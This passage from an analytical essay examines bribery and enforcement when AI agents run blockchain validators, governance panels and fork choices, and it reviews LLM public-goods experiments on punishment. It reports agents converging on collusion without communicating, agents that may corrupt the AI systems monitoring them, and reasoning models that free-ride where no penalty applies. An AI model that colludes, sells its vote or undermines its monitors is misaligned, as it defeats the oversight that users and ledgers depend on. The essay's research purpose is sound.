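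The calculation also assumes that corrupt members lose their deposits. If three of the seven are corrupt, the other four don't have enough votes to punish them. The panel then has the weakness that Chung and Liu-Zhang found among validators. Unless Ruan and Zhang's watchdog can act without the panel's votes, members might accept bribes worth far less than their deposits. Prosecution and damage to their reputations might still deter them, since they are people whom a court can reach.

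AgentCity also depends on the blockchain underneath it. Ruan and Zhang assume that the ledger works as intended and rely on the blockchain's own defences against attacks. They accept that nothing in their design would help if both the panel and most of the agents were corrupt.

Ruan and Zhang's main experiment has 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial. Halfway through, it adds 15 more adversarial agents, including five that vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this is the easiest kind of collusion to detect. A fixed rule stands in for the human panel. Because that rule can't be bribed, even excellent results wouldn't show that the panel is safe from corruption.

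*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) makes a broader case for the same separation of powers. The "logic monopoly" of the title is an agent's power to plan, carry out and evaluate its own work. Ruan argues that careful agents lose business to careless ones because safety raises their costs, and that institutions should build safety into the system instead of making it a burden on each participant. In the proposed system, secure hardware records what agents do, enforcement agents collect the records, and an institution takes offenders' stakes. A "Judicial DAO", an online organization that acts as a court, settles disputes.

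This applies the automatic-penalty view to a whole economy of agents. Ordinary agents would no longer have to punish one another, but the enforcement agents and the court would still have to do their jobs. If the court's members voted by simple majority, a guilty agent could try the bribe in Braun and Haeusle's example, where 1,000 members acquitted a contractor for a dollar each. Ruan tries to prevent capture by placing overseers and the agents they oversee in separate institutions, which makes collusion between them harder but doesn't give an overseer a reason to refuse a bribe. The paper illustrates the system with a hypothetical international payment but doesn't test it against bribery.

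Idowu and colleagues expect the same difficulty wherever AI systems do the monitoring, because the agents may corrupt the systems that watch them. They write that preventing this requires "governance of the governance layer".

### Agents that run validators

The clearest gain from having AI agents run validators is cheaper checking. In the earlier example, checking a block cost 1 dollar and was worthwhile only if more than one block in 1,000 was invalid. If an agent can check a block for 1 cent, that threshold falls to one in 100,000. A ledger would then need far fewer planted errors to keep its validators diligent, but it would still need some.

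The effect of shared models is harder to predict. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 validators in the first section's example run the same model with the same instructions. If attackers can block every penalty, an agent that treats the other validators' choices as fixed accepts any bribe above 10,000 dollars, as before. Its 299 copies get the same offer, reason the same way and accept too.

But an agent might realise that its copies will do whatever it does, and so treat its choice as deciding 300 votes. If those votes raised the collusion's chance of success by 50 percentage points, the agent should refuse any offer below 500,000 dollars, which is half of its 1-million-dollar share of the damage. Small validators would then have the same reason to resist as a large owner, even though their stakes were small.

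Relying on this would be risky. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model are more likely to converge on collusion without communicating. They recommend a mixture of models and cite work by Keppo and colleagues (2025) in which AI agents colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms varied. A mixture also prevents one fault from corrupting every validator at once, but it would weaken any reason to refuse collusion that depended on the agents being copies of each other.

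An honest AI model doesn't guarantee an honest validator either. In the theoretical model of Reynouard and colleagues, an agent that can't change its software counts as an altruist. But the owner of an AI validator usually can change the software, and an owner who wants a bribe can replace an honest agent with one that will take it. The owner could give up that freedom through a commitment device like the one Sun and colleagues proposed, but members of a cartel could use the same device to reassure one another.

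### Agents that choose forks

Agents may help most as watchers, because the effort of judging a fork discourages ordinary users. In the earlier example, that effort cost each user the equivalent of 20 dollars, for an expected benefit of a tenth of a cent. If an agent did the same work for 1 cent, a strictly selfish user would still not bother. But many people who wouldn't give up 20 dollars for the common good would give up a cent, and a software company could turn on checking by default.

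Shared models would also make it easier for users to choose the same fork. A user who knows that most other people's agents run the same model and have seen the same evidence can expect them to pick the same fork. But forged evidence that fools one agent would fool them all. The few companies that supply the models would also gain much of the influence over forks that developers and exchanges have today, which would make them obvious targets for pressure or bribes.

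None of this helps if all the agents follow the price of each fork's currency, as Buterin suggested for machines that can't judge a dispute, because some of them have to look at the evidence.

### Do language models pay to punish?

Experiments with language models give some idea of how agents behave when they have to give something up to punish others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents at a time play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target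 one.

The table compares the models with human players in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer, and o3-mini appears at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
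| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

Every model used rewards more than punishments, unlike the humans. GPT-4o hardly punished at all. The first four models in the table, which don't reason at length before answering, never free rode, while most of the reasoning models did.

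For o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, the share of free riders is almost the same as the share of choices to join the group without sanctions. These agents apparently contributed their tokens only where others could fine them. That supports the view that a credible penalty can replace public spirit, but it also suggests that such agents will move to places without penalties if they can.

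Punishment was sometimes wasteful. With o3-mini at high effort, agents earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if no one had contributed. Contributions can only raise the average, and a reward moves a token from one agent to another, so punishment must have caused the loss. This result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

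Two studies from 2026 raise doubts about whether fines make language models cooperate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which it could make the comparison. Contributions fell most among the models that punished most, and the two models whose contributions did not change never paid to punish. The fines may have reduced contributions, but the models may also have fined more because contributions were falling.

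*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size it tested, though a model with 32 billion parameters did aim its fines at low contributors. The punishment an agent received barely correlated with the punishment it handed out in the next round (between −0.13 and 0.12), so the agents showed little sign of revenge. This could make enforcement safer, because people who expect revenge may be afraid to punish. It also suggests that agents may lack the anger that led Fehr and Gächter's subjects to punish strangers at a loss.

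These games are only indirect evidence about validators, because validators pay almost nothing to vote for a penalty and mainly give up the bribes they turn down.

### Punishing non-punishers

In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, agents got new names every round, so nobody could single out an agent that had failed to punish earlier. The game in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) would allow this, because agents see every player's past contributions and punishments. However, in the punishment stage, agents are instructed to look at the current round's contributions, with no mention of failures to punish.

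*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tests second-order punishment directly, using the strategies from Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model. Eight agents in two groups split restaurant bills equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal at the others' expense. Some agents have instructions to act as "moralists", who order the cheap meal, punish those who don't, and punish anyone who fails to punish. After each meal, an agent compares its earnings with a randomly chosen agent's, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other earned more.

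Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the agents followed their assigned strategies and that explicit punishment strengthened cooperation. This shows that a language model can act as a moralist when told to, but not that it would choose to, or that it would continue if somebody paid it to stop. Neither this study nor the one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues lets a cheat bribe the enforcers.

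### A game with bribes

A simple experiment could add bribery. Nine agents each deposit 100 tokens, and in each round one of them can gain 80 by cheating. An agent that cheats loses its deposit if at least six of the nine vote to take it. If the vote fails, every agent loses 10 tokens. The cheater may offer 20 tokens to any agent that votes against the penalty.

A cheat that loses its deposit ends up 20 tokens worse off, but if it can offer bribes, it can buy the three votes it needs for 60 tokens and finish 10 ahead. A selfish agent will sell its vote even if that vote decides the result, because the bribe is twice its own share of the damage. An agent that refuses gives up money for the sake of the group.

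Researchers could compare this game with one in which the software takes the deposit automatically and another in which agents vote but can't offer bribes. If cheating is common only when agents can offer bribes, automatic penalties have moved the need for public spirit to the voters. If cheating is rare in all three games, even among agents told only to maximise their owners' earnings, the agents don't need public spirit in this setting.

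A further version could let agents pay to fine those who sold their votes, and then to fine those who didn't help punish the sellers. Comparing groups that run one model with groups that run several would show whether copies of a model tend to resist together or sell their votes together. The researchers should also vary the name of the penalty, as *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* did with its fines, in case the models are reacting to the word "punishment".

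An agent's instructions may matter more than the model it runs on. If agents refuse bribes by default but accept them when told to maximise earnings, the models have something like public spirit, but their owners can override it. Whether AI validators took bribes would then depend on what their owners wanted and whether anyone could stop the owners from changing the instructions.
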